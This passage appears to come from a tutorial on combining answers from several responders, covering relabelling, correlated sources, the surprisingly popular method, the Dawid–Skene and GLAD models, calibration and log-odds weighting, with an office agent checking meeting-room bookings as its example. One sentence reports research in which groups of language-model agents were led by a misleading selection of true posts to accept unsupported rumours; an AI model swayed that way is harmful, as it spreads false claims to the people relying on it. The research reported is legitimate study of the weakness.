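Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) found less support for relabelling in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*. They compared the two strategies on 12 real datasets, using a fixed number of labels and simulated workers who were right only 55% of the time, and relabelling helped on five. The first factor that mattered was the kind of model being trained. Scattered mistakes have little effect on a simple model, such as one that looks for a single age above which people count as senior citizens, because the correct labels outnumber them. A flexible model, such as a deep decision tree, can learn a special case for each wrong label, so it needs cleaner data.

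The second factor was the budget, with second opinions more useful when it was small. In simulations with a decision tree and 75% accurate workers, relabelling gave better results up to about 60,000 labels, after which it was better to label more examples once each. With 55% accurate workers, the change came at about 4,000 labels. Given enough examples, the model learns the pattern despite the noise. An office agent with a few hundred emails is at the small end of this range, where second opinions work well. It also needs accurate labels for the emails it uses to test itself, whatever it trains on.

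These simulations all assume that each extra label is independent of the earlier ones, which favours relabelling. Labels from real responders are often not independent.

### When agreement is only repetition

If Ben says the room is free and the agent asks him again, he will almost certainly say the same thing, for the same reason. An agent that counts his two answers as two votes becomes more confident without learning anything. Language models can make the same mistake when a claim appears several times in what they read. Asking again is useful for catching slips, such as a typo or a misread question, and it can help a little with numbers. *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, a blog post, describes the claim that averaging two guesses by the same person beats either guess alone. Studies that tested this have had mixed results, and averaging doesn't work for answers like "free" and "booked".

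Different people can also repeat the same source. Suppose five colleagues answer, each is right 70% of the time, and all five got their information from the sheet on the door. They are all wrong whenever the sheet is wrong, so their majority vote is right 70% of the time, compared with 83.7% if they were independent. If three read the sheet and the other two look inside the room, the three always outvote the two, so accuracy is still 70% and asking the other two doesn't improve it. If only two of the five read the sheet and the rest are independent, accuracy is 78.4%, the same as for three independent people.

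A standard statistical formula estimates roughly how much information is lost when answers are partly dependent. If each pair of responders has correlation r, then n answers carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Five answers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent answers, and with a correlation of 1, any number of answers is worth only one.

The same thing happens with AI agents. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents read the same misleading selection of true posts. The groups still accepted unsupported rumours by majority vote more than half the time.

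### Detecting dependence

The easiest test is to ask each person "How do you know?", as in the previous section. If Ben and Cal both mention the sheet, the agent should count them as one source. When it can't ask, it has to look for patterns in the answers.

Shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. If Ben and Cal both give the correct four-digit extension for reception, they may each know it. If they both give the same wrong extension, it's unlikely to be chance, because they could have given thousands of other wrong numbers. They probably read the same old phone list. Truth discovery researchers have used this idea to find websites that copy one another.

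Shared wrong answers to yes/no questions are weaker evidence of a shared source, because two people who are both wrong always give the same answer. The agent has to compare how often they agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent. Ben and Cal are each right 60% of the time. With independent errors, they would both be right on 36% of questions and both be wrong on 16%, so they would agree on 52%. If they agree on 80 of 100 questions, they almost certainly share a source, but five questions would be too few to tell.

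Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, estimate such links and use them to choose whom to ask. In their example, five radiologists at a hospital label X-rays, and asking all five about every image costs too much. The model gives each expert a hidden set of probabilities over the possible labels and learns how these are correlated across the experts and an automatic classifier. After each vote, it predicts the remaining experts' votes and uses the predictions to decide whether to ask another expert, and which one. On two medical tasks and two sets of everyday images, this method took fewer questions than others.

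So the office agent should ask Ann next if Cal nearly always repeats Ben. But Kelly and colleagues try to predict what the whole panel would say, and they treat that as the truth. If all five radiologists learned the same mistake in training, the method will predict that mistake, and the prediction will count as correct.

### Picking the answer that is more common than people expected

A majority can be wrong even when nobody copies or is careless. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) traces this to information that points the same way whatever the truth is. Imagine a clue that 80% of people would notice if the answer were A and 70% would notice if it were B. The clue slightly favours A, so it is reasonable for people who notice it to vote for A. If the truth is B, 70% of people vote for the wrong answer, and asking more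 people makes a wrong majority more likely. Condorcet's condition fails because each person has only a 30% chance of being right on this question.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that needs no track records. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted. The paper's example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city in the state, and they expect almost everyone to agree. The people who say no tend to know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many others will get it wrong. More people therefore say no than the group predicted, so the method picks "no", which is correct.

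To see why this should work, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% if it were not. People know these two rates but don't know which case is real, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual yes vote is 60%. This is lower than the average prediction, which indicates that "yes" is the less likely answer. Prelec and colleagues prove that with enough ideal respondents the method always selects the answer that the available evidence best supports. They also show that no rule that uses only people's votes and their confidence can do this, because two questions with opposite answers can produce identical votes and confidence. The proof relies on the demanding assumption that people know how others would vote in each case.

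Experiments tested the method on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged as benign or malignant, and prices of twentieth-century art. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals, where common misconceptions are easy to find, and 14% on general knowledge. In the art questions, most people assumed that an unfamiliar work was cheap, because most art is. An average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 piece above $30,000, but the majority vote of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The method corrected this shared bias by, in effect, lowering the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from a half to about a quarter.

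The surprisingly popular method has done less well at predicting events. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (2018) reported that the method outperformed every alternative, including media experts and a statistical rating system, over a season of American football. That result was due to a coding error. Lee, Danileiko and Vi corrected it in *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”*, which lowered the method's score from 174 to 170 correct predictions in 256 games, slightly below the score from taking the most common prediction.

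*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three further preregistered tests.

| Predictions | Items | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 216 | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, top fifth on a knowledge quiz | 216 | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 2018 US elections, everyone | 110 | 79.1% | 80.0% |
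| Elections, perfect scorers on a quiz | 110 | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Elections, self-declared experts | 110 | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Basketball, mostly keen fans | 465 | 65.9% | 67.3% |

Rutchick and colleagues read this as promising for people with tested knowledge, which seems generous. The gains among the quiz-tested groups amount to two and a half football games and three and a half elections, which luck could easily produce, and a statistical forecasting site beat the method in all three domains. The pattern does make sense, though, because the method is meant to find a minority who know something that others don't. Some people may know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania when most don't, but nobody knows the score of a football game before it starts.

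More recent work extends the idea to rankings. Four items can be ranked in 24 orders, and few people could predict what share of others would pick each one. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) asked for a much simpler prediction, such as which item most others would put first. In a study with 720 people and questions on geography, films and art, these predictions helped the method beat ordinary voting rules.

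An agent can also weight people's answers by using their predictions about others. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, give more weight to people whose probability differs more from what they expect the average to be. If two people both expect an average of 50%, the one who says 80% gets six times the weight of the one who says 55%. On 500 school science statements, this method beat plain averaging and two more elaborate methods. It would also give a large weight to a confidently misinformed person who knows that others disagree, so it depends on such people being rarer than experts.

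The office agent should not use the surprisingly popular method with three people. When two say "free" and one says "booked", "booked" has a third of the votes. The method picks "booked" unless the three predicted, on average, that more than a third would say it, and people in the majority usually expect less disagreement than that. In a group this small, the method therefore nearly always picks the answer of the person who disagrees, which is right if that person is Ann but wrong if it is Ben.

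### Responders who ask the same chatbot

Crowd workers used to be a fairly safe source of independent answers because they were strangers in different places with no easy way to confer. Many of them can now ask a language model. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used one when asked to summarise research abstracts. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the share at about 30% when workers had no instructions about using one. Asking them not to, and making it harder to copy and paste, cut this by roughly half. Both estimates concern writing tasks, where a chatbot saves the most effort, so they probably overstate use on yes/no questions at the time. But chatbots have since become far better and far more common, and the shares may be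 quite different today.

If ten workers paste a question into the same chatbot, they return one answer ten times, which an agent that counts votes can mistake for ten independent answers. The workers did not copy from the same website or door sheet, and each may look careful and well informed.

Work on AI agents that share a model shows more clearly how much this can distort a vote. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, built 13 question-answering agents on five families of language model. Six used the same small Llama model with different instructions or search tools, four used Qwen models, and the other three each used a different model. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the six Llama agents were the worst of the 13 (43–49% correct) and the four Qwen agents were the best (76–83%), so the weakest family had the most votes.

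Berti-Equille's method gives less weight to agents from the same model family. In its simplest form, each agent's vote is divided by the size of its family, so the six Llama agents together count as one vote. If the deciding agent doesn't know which model each responder uses, it can group responders by how often they give the same answer. The method then runs the usual truth-discovery loop, though most of the benefit comes from the weighting.

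| Questions | Majority vote | Discount by model family | Best single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (160 exam questions) | 62.4% | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| SciQ (160 school science questions) | 96.9% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| TruthfulQA (100 questions on common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 58.6% | 80.1% |
| ARC (160 school reasoning questions) | 84.7% | 87.9% | 90.5% |

Only the gain on MMLU was statistically significant. On a larger set of 10,000 MMLU questions, the gain shrank to about three percentage points (from 67.4% to 70.7%). On SciQ, nearly every agent was right, so there was little to correct. On TruthfulQA, the discounted vote did worse than majority vote, though not significantly.

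The older methods for estimating accuracy from agreement did badly on MMLU. The Dawid–Skene model scored 50%, well below majority vote, and rated the Llama agents as the most reliable because they kept agreeing with one another. It worked well on simulated agents with independent errors, so it failed on MMLU because the agents' errors were dependent. Checking for shared mistakes also failed when Berti-Equille added a bloc of agents that all gave the same wrong answer. The bloc soon became the majority, so a method that measured mistakes against the current best guess treated the bloc's answers as correct and found no shared mistakes to penalise. Counting raw agreement avoids this problem because it doesn't require a guess about the truth.

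Discounting makes the vote less accurate when the largest group is also the best. Berti-Equille tried 2,852 smaller combinations of the agents across the four sets of questions. On MMLU, the discounted vote beat majority vote in 98% of randomly chosen combinations when the largest family was weaker than the others, but lost in 84% when the largest family was the most accurate. Adding ten slightly altered copies of the best agent raised the accuracy of majority vote from 61% to 81%, while the discounted vote stayed at about 71% because it ignored the good extra votes. Discounting would also hurt accuracy in an office where four people agree because they all checked the booking system, which is usually right.

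The answers alone didn't show which case applied. Berti-Equille tested two statistics for telling the cases apart, and neither was reliable. Picking the agent that did best on 20 questions with known answers, and ignoring the other 12 agents, scored 80.5% on MMLU, compared with 71.1% for the discounted vote.

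## Measuring how accurate each responder is

The office agent can build track records for Ann, Ben and Cal by asking them gold questions or by checking how often they agree with one another. Gold questions measure accuracy directly but take up people's time. Checking agreement takes no more of their time, since the agent has already collected the answers, but it makes people who share a mistake look accurate.

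### Asking questions with known answers

*Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017), which compares methods for combining crowd workers' answers, describes two ways to use gold questions. The employer can give workers a qualification test before they start, or hide gold questions among the ordinary ones. Many workers won't take an unpaid test, and hiding gold questions means paying for answers the employer already has. Zheng and colleagues also warn that neither approach is sure to improve the final answers.

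Gold questions need to resemble the real ones. If the office agent asks about bookings it made itself, everyone who checks the calendar will answer correctly. Their scores will then overstate their accuracy on the questions that matter most, where the calendar is ambiguous.

An agent with few gold questions also has to decide when to ask them. Jung and Lease (2015), in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, tried to predict whether a worker's next answer would be right, using 49 people's judgments of whether web pages matched a search. They compared using all the gold questions at the start with saving some for later. Saving some tended to work better when there were fewer than 25 gold questions, which makes sense if people learn, tire or stop trying. In one version of their method, unchecked answers counted for less the longer it had been since the last check, from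 full weight to a half, then a third, and so on.

### How slowly certainty grows

Suppose Ann, whose true accuracy is 90%, gets 16 out of 20 gold questions right. Her measured accuracy is 80%, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 92%. Someone with 90% accuracy would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time.

| Gold questions right | Share right | 95% range for true accuracy |
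|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

Halving the range takes about four times as many questions. No colleague will answer 400 test questions about meeting rooms, so the office agent must accept wide ranges. Telling a good responder from a poor one takes fewer questions than measuring either one's accuracy precisely. If Ann and Ben each answer five gold questions, Ben has a 21% chance of doing at least as well as Ann. With 20 questions each, the chance is under 2%.

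A cautious agent can use the bottom of the range as its trust score. Jung and Lease do this with a slightly wider range, which gives 56% for 16 correct out of 20 and only 29% for three out of three, so a lucky start doesn't help Ben much. But new colleagues have low scores until they have answered a lot of questions, however good they are.

Another option is to pull small records towards the group average:

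trust score = (number right + m × group average) / (number asked + m)

This treats each person as having already answered m imaginary questions at the group's average accuracy. Suppose the group average is 70% and m is 10. If Ben gets three out of three right, his trust score is (3 + 7)/(3 + 10), or 77%. If Ann gets 18 out of 20 right, hers is (18 + 7)/(20 + 10), or 83%. Ben would have ranked higher on raw scores, with 100% to Ann's 90%.

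The right value of m depends on how much people really differ in accuracy. If their accuracies have average a and variance v, a standard choice is m = a(1 − a)/v − 1. For Ann, Ben and Cal, a is 0.7 and v is 0.02, so m is 9.5. When people are nearly alike, v is small and m is large, so someone needs a long record before their estimate moves far from the average. The spread varies a lot between tasks. Among the 2,571 people who labelled everyday pictures for one dataset in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, the standard deviation of accuracy was 6 percentage points. Among 20 people who labelled photos of lookalike animals, it was 15 points.

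An agent that knows nothing about the group can add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each responder's record. Everyone then starts at an estimated accuracy of 50%, and a responder who gets three out of three right is rated at 80%. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) rates automatic judges of language-model output this way.

### Different subjects, different mistakes

Suppose 17 of Ann's 20 gold questions were about the floor where she sits, and she got them all right. The other three were about upstairs, and she got one right. Her overall score is 90%, but the agent has little reason to trust her about upstairs.

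It also has little evidence against her, since she has answered only three questions about upstairs rooms. The agent can use the same formula as before, with Ann's own overall score in place of the group average. Her score for upstairs rooms is then (1 + 9)/(3 + 10), or 77%. If she keeps getting questions about upstairs wrong, the score will keep falling.

Zheng and colleagues found no consistent benefit from methods that model each worker's skill in several topics. They suspect the methods estimated those skills badly. Some of the methods had to infer the topics from the answers alone. The office agent already has each room's floor number, so keeping a separate score for each floor should work better for it.

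Accuracy can also depend on what the right answer is. In one of Zheng and colleagues' datasets, workers judged whether two product listings described the same item. They were good at recognising different products, because one mismatch settles the question. They were worse at recognising identical ones, which requires checking every detail. A confusion matrix records both rates. For example, a colleague who tends to assume that a room is in use might have this one:

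| | Answers "booked" | Answers "free" |
|---|---|---|
| Room is booked | 80% | 20% |
| Room is free | 30% | 70% |

If half the rooms are booked, this person is right 78% of the time when they say "free" and 73% of the time when they say "booked", so "free" is their more reliable answer.

### Working out accuracy from agreement

Without gold questions, the agent can still learn something from how often people agree with each other. If two people have accuracies a and b and make independent errors, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Ann therefore agrees with Ben on 58% of questions and with Cal on 58%, while Ben and Cal agree on 52%. Ann agrees with the others far less often than she is right because they are often wrong.

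Three agreement rates are enough to work out three accuracies, provided everyone is equally accurate on booked and free rooms. For each pair, double the agreement rate and subtract one. The result equals (2a − 1)(2b − 1), which is 0.16 for Ann and Ben, 0.16 for Ann and Cal, and 0.04 for Ben and Cal. Multiplying Ann's two figures and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² for Ann alone:

0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

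The square root is 0.8, so Ann's accuracy is 90%. The agent has found this without knowing a single right answer.

How often two people agree is not enough to show how accurate each of them is. Ben and Cal would agree on 52% of questions if both were right 60% of the time, but also if one were right 90% of the time and the other 52.5%.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates when questions have any number of possible answers and people's errors depend on the right answer. They applied their method to patient records, which contain errors even when nobody can check the true response.

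The model gives each responder r a confusion matrix, in which C_r(k, l) is the probability that r answers l when the truth is k. It also uses π(k), the share of questions whose true answer is k, and q_i(k), the current probability that k is the right answer to question i. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start from majority vote. Set q_i(k) to 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the others.
2. Estimate the confusion matrices. C_r(k, l) is the sum of q_i(k) over the questions where r answered l, divided by the sum of q_i(k) over all the questions r answered. π(k) is the average of q_i(k) over all questions.
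3. Re-estimate the answers. For each possible answer k, multiply π(k) by C_r(k, l) for every responder, where l is the answer that responder gave. Divide by the total over all k, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until little changes.

Suppose the office agent has asked all three colleagues the same 100 questions, and half the rooms are booked. If the colleagues are 90%, 60% and 60% accurate, their answers would on average form the patterns below. The last column shows the result of one full round.

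| Ann | Ben | Cal | Questions | Majority vote | Probability of "booked" after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| booked | booked | booked | 17 | booked | 98% |
| booked | booked | free | 12 | booked | 82% |
| booked | free | booked | 12 | booked | 82% |
| booked | free | free | 9 | free | 31% |
| free | booked | booked | 9 | booked | 69% |
| free | booked | free | 12 | free | 18% |
| free | free | booked | 12 | free | 18% |
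| free | free | free | 17 | free | 2% |

Majority vote picks "booked" for 50 rooms. Ann said "booked" for 41 of them, and Ben and Cal for 38 each. The first estimates of accuracy on booked rooms are 82%, 76% and 76%, and the free rooms give the same figures. Ann already comes first, but the gap is much too small because majority vote counted her wrong on all 18 questions where she disagreed with both Ben and Cal, although she was right on about 14 of them.

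Now take the nine questions where Ann said "booked" and the others said "free". Step 3 compares two products:

booked: 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.0236

free: 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.0520

"Booked" gets 0.0236 out of a total of 0.0756, or 31%. "Free" is still more likely, but Ann now gets partial credit for her answer when the agent returns to step 2. The simple loop in the politicians example got stuck because it treated each round's winner as a fact. Keeping probabilities instead lets the estimates keep changing.

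The second round estimates Ann's accuracy at 78% and the others' at 70%. By the sixth, the model chooses Ann's answer even when both others disagree with her. After 100 rounds, the estimates are about 86% for Ann and 61% for the others, and it takes several hundred more to reach 90% and 60%. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". It is especially slow here because only three people respond and two are barely more accurate than a coin flip, so a program that stops after a fixed number of rounds may stop too early.

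### When errors are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities in step 3 is correct only if people make independent errors. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested a case where errors are far from independent. They asked each of seven language models ten times whether each response matched a reference answer. On the set of responses that was half right and half wrong, ten judgments carried as much information as one or two independent ones.

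A simpler relative of the Dawid–Skene model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of judging model, instructions and data. Its 95% ranges for how often a judging model accepted a wrong answer never contained the rate calculated from human labels. Adding a parameter for the correlation between repeated judgments fixed most of this on the half-and-half set, where 90% of the ranges then contained the right value. Asking one model ten times is an extreme case of dependence, but the Dawid–Skene model went wrong in much the same way with Berti-Equille's Llama agents.

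### The mirror solution

The model also requires most responders to do better than chance. If we reverse the correct estimates for the 100 questions, Ann is right 10% of the time, Ben and Cal are right 40% of the time, and every booked room is free. These reversed estimates predict exactly the same answers as the correct ones.

For example, suppose a room is booked, and Ann says "booked" while Ben and Cal say "free". With the original accuracies, the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. In the reversed version, the room is free, Ann is wrong with probability 0.9, and Ben and Cal are each right with probability 0.4, so the probability is again 0.144. The earlier calculation from agreement rates had the same ambiguity, because −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64 and would make Ann's accuracy 10%.

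Collecting more answers cannot settle which version is true. Starting from majority vote normally leads to the version in which most people are usually right, and *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* relies on this for its own models. But that version is wrong if most people share a misconception.

Under Zhang and Martinez's weaker condition, a judge must accept right answers more often than wrong ones. The smallest model they tested accepted 79% of wrong answers in one setting but still met the condition because it accepted right answers slightly more often.

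A few gold questions can show whether Ann is usually right or usually wrong. Each correct answer is nine times as likely if her accuracy is 90% as if it is 10%, so two correct answers make the odds 81 to 1 in favor of 90%. The agent would need far more questions to measure her accuracy precisely. Once the agent knows that a responder is usually wrong, it can reverse their answers, so, as Li points out, someone who is right 30% of the time provides as much information as someone who is right 70% of the time.

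### Hard questions and other clues

The Dawid–Skene model treats all questions with the same right answer as equally hard. GLAD, a model from 2009, lets difficulty vary from question to question. It sets a person's probability of answering correctly to 1/(1 + e^(−ad)), where a is the person's ability and d is how easy the question is. Ann's 90% accuracy on an ordinary question (d = 1) corresponds to an ability of 2.2, and Ben's 60% to 0.4. On a hard question with d = 0.25, Ann's chance of being right falls to 63% and Ben's to 53%. On an easy one with d = 3, Ann is almost certain to be right and Ben's chance is 77%.

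GLAD estimates abilities, difficulties and answers together, again by alternating between them. A mistake on a hard question lowers someone's rating less than a mistake on an easy one, which is fairer to a colleague who gets the hard questions. But GLAD gives anyone with positive ability at least a 50% chance of being right, however hard the question, so it can't describe trick questions well, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* adapts older models from educational testing that subtract difficulty from ability, so a hard enough question can push anyone's chance below 50%.

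An agent often has information about the item itself, such as whether a meeting room has a calendar entry and whether the organiser is away. Raykar and colleagues proposed in 2010 that a system use such features to train a classifier while it estimates the answers and each person's accuracy. The classifier's prediction for each item replaces the overall share π(k) in step 3. The system then retrains the classifier on the revised answers and repeats the process.

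Suppose the classifier gives an 80% chance that the three o'clock room is booked. If Ann answers "booked" and two others answer "free", the chance that it is booked is now 65%, up from 31%, using the accuracies from the first round. The classifier can help even when only one person has answered. But it can also learn the responders' shared mistakes and then appear to confirm them.

### Comparisons with majority vote

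Zheng and colleagues tested 17 methods on five sets of real crowd answers. These are the results for three of the methods on the four sets with fixed choices:

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these two products the same? | 89.7% | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| Is this tweet positive about the company? | 93.3% | 96.0% | 95.2% |
| How relevant is this document? (four choices) | 54.2% | 61.3% | 53.6% |
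| How adult is this website? (four choices) | 36.0% | 36.1% | 36.5% |

The Dawid–Skene model gained the most on document relevance, and no method helped much with the websites. The Dawid–Skene model's advantage on products was larger than it appears in the table. Most pairs in that set were different products, so a method could score well by nearly always answering "different". The Dawid–Skene model had an F1 score of 71.6%, compared with 60.2% for GLAD and 59.1% for majority vote. F1 combines the share of real matches a method finds with the share of its claimed matches that are real. GLAD took 15 minutes on this set, and the Dawid–Skene model took 1.5 seconds.

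No method was best on every dataset. Two methods that rate each worker with a single number did worse than majority vote on document relevance. On the fifth dataset, where people scored the emotion in a text from −100 to 100, a plain average beat every method that estimated workers' accuracy. Zheng and colleagues also found that most workers answered only a few questions, which leaves little evidence for rating them.

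More recent comparisons gave similar results. In a simulation for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the Dawid–Skene model recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than majority vote. The advantage fell to about three points when no one gave deliberately wrong answers, and rose to about ten when people missed one kind of item more often than the other. The simulated people made independent errors, as the model assumes, so real gains may well be smaller. The models in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* came first on four of six real datasets, but by small margins.

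### How far to trust the probabilities

The office agent needs to know how likely its best guess is to be right. It might act on a 70% chance that the room is free but store "free" as a label only if the chance is at least 95%. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated probability of 95% are right about 95% of the time.

Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, compared the probability of being right that different methods gave their answers with the methods' actual accuracy on 39 sets of human answers. The majority's share of the vote was too low when treated as its probability of being right, while the Dawid–Skene model and GLAD gave probabilities that were too high. The average gap was 12.0 percentage points for majority vote, 13.6 for the Dawid–Skene model and 13.7 for GLAD.

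Condorcet's theorem explains why the majority's vote share understates the chance that its answer is right. If many people answer independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority's share stays near 70% even though its answer is almost certainly right. Singer and colleagues prove that vote shares in a large enough crowd are well calibrated only if people are almost never wrong.

They also prove that the ideal weighted vote is perfectly calibrated when its assumptions hold. The Dawid–Skene model is therefore probably overconfident because it counts shared errors as separate evidence and estimates accuracies from too few answers. The results fit at least the second explanation, since on the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and ten answers per item, the gap shrank to 5.4 points for the Dawid–Skene model but stayed at 12.3 for majority vote.

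An agent can correct overconfidence by using questions whose answers it knows. Temperature scaling, a common method, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, a 99% probability becomes 91%. The agent chooses the T that best fits the known answers. Scaling changes how sure the agent is, but never which answer it ranks first. It cut the gap to 5.9 points for the Dawid–Skene model and 6.1 for GLAD, but only to 10.6 for majority vote. Singer and colleagues reduced the gap for majority vote to 8.5 points by averaging majority vote's probabilities with those of the Dawid–Skene model before scaling, so that one method's underconfidence offset the other's overconfidence.

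### How far a few known answers help

An agent can combine gold questions with agreement. *Crowdsourcing* (2012), a set of lecture slides, suggests that agreement is usually enough, but that gold questions may be worth having when each person has answered fewer than 20 questions, when most people are poor at the task, or when one answer is much rarer than the other.

Gold questions are also harder to use when one answer is rare. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) tests a version of the Dawid–Skene model that estimates the confusion matrices from gold questions and then keeps them fixed. If only one room in ten is booked, 20 randomly chosen gold questions will include about two booked rooms, which is almost no evidence about how people answer when a room is booked, so the office agent should choose extra gold questions about booked rooms.

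Gold questions can also replace majority vote as the starting point. The starting point matters when there are only two responders, because many pairs of accuracies can fit the same agreement between them. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had two language models classify comments in computer code. The researchers used 400 human labels to set the first confusion matrices and then ran the usual steps.

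Known answers are less help in judging individual items when the responders are weak. Zhang and Martinez found that a labelled subset improved their estimate of how many responses were right overall, but it didn't help identify which ones were right when a model accepted right and wrong responses at nearly the same rate. Gold questions can show that Ben's answers are close to coin flips, but they can't make his next answer more informative.

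Li measured how many known answers an agent needs to turn judgments into good probabilities. The responders were 104 automatic judges comparing pairs of language-model outputs. Reaching a certain level of error took 75 known answers with all the judges and more than 300 with only the five most accurate. Results improved sharply at about 30 known answers, but only for the correction method Li used, so 30 is not a general minimum. People also answer far fewer questions than automatic judges do, and an office has three or four colleagues to ask rather than 104.

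### How people judge advisers

People face the same problem when deciding whose advice to trust. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) reports three experiments in which participants saw two boxes of dots for a sixth of a second and judged which had more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. After each judgment, a virtual adviser gave an opinion, and participants could change their minds. Only half of the participants then found out whether their final answer was right.

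In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. Some advisers were right 80% of the time and others 60%. Participants trusted the accurate advisers more, and the researchers found no reliable difference between those who got feedback and those who didn't. Agreement was a useful but weak guide to accuracy. Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with the better advisers on 62% of questions and with the worse ones on 54%, a difference of only eight points when the advisers' accuracy differs by 20.

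The second experiment, with another 46 people, broke the link between agreement and accuracy. The researchers controlled how often each adviser agreed with participants who were right and with participants who were wrong:

| Adviser | Agrees when the participant is right | Agrees when the participant is wrong | Accuracy | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agreeable | 93% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
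| Accurate, disagreeable | 79% | 17% | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, agreeable | 79% | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, disagreeable | 64% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The inaccurate but agreeable adviser is like a colleague who reads the same out-of-date sheet. This adviser agreed with participants slightly more often when they were wrong, so its agreement should have made them less confident.

With feedback, participants' trust depended mostly on accuracy, though they still trusted advisers somewhat more for agreeing with them. Without feedback, their trust ratings followed agreement and showed no effect of accuracy. Accurate advisers still influenced their decisions somewhat more, though this result was at the edge of statistical significance. The researchers suggest that people give more weight to agreement when they feel sure of their own answer. This helps because people are more often right when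 they feel sure.

That strategy can go wrong too. In the third experiment, 48 people judged three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with them equally often. One agreed mainly when the participant was confident, as someone with the same biases might. Participants gave this adviser the highest trust ratings when they got no feedback, and the lowest when they did. An office agent that scores Ann, Ben and Cal against its own confident guesses would be like the participants without feedback. It would need some gold questions to notice that the colleague who always agrees with it is often wrong.

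## Combining answers by track record

Once the office agent has a trust score for each colleague, it can give more weight to those who are right more often. The arithmetic is easiest in the ideal case, where the agent knows for certain that Ann is right 90% of the time and that Ben and Cal are each right 60% of the time.

### From accuracy to weight

Suppose that rooms with an ambiguous calendar entry turn out to be booked half the time. Ann says this one is booked. She would say so with probability 0.9 if it were booked and 0.1 if it were free, so her answer is nine times as likely if the room is booked. Ben's "free" is 1.5 times as likely if the room is free (0.6 divided by 0.4), and so is Cal's. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the starting odds by each of these ratios:

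odds that the room is booked = 1 × 9 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 4

Odds of four to one are a probability of 80%, so the agent should believe Ann and expect to be wrong in one out of five such cases.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote. A responder with accuracy p gets the log-odds weight ln(p/(1 − p)), and the agent adds up the weights behind each answer and chooses the answer with the larger total. Ann's weight is 2.20. Ben and Cal have 0.405 each, or 0.81 together, so Ann's answer wins by 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4.

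| Accuracy | Log-odds weight | Colleagues at 60% needed to outvote this person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 3 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 6 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 12 |

Log-odds is a better weight than accuracy itself because it gives no weight to somebody who answers by tossing a coin, who would otherwise get half a vote. With accuracy as the weight, Ben and Cal would wrongly beat Ann by 1.2 to 0.9. The same mistake kept the simple truth-discovery loop on the wrong birthplace for Obama.

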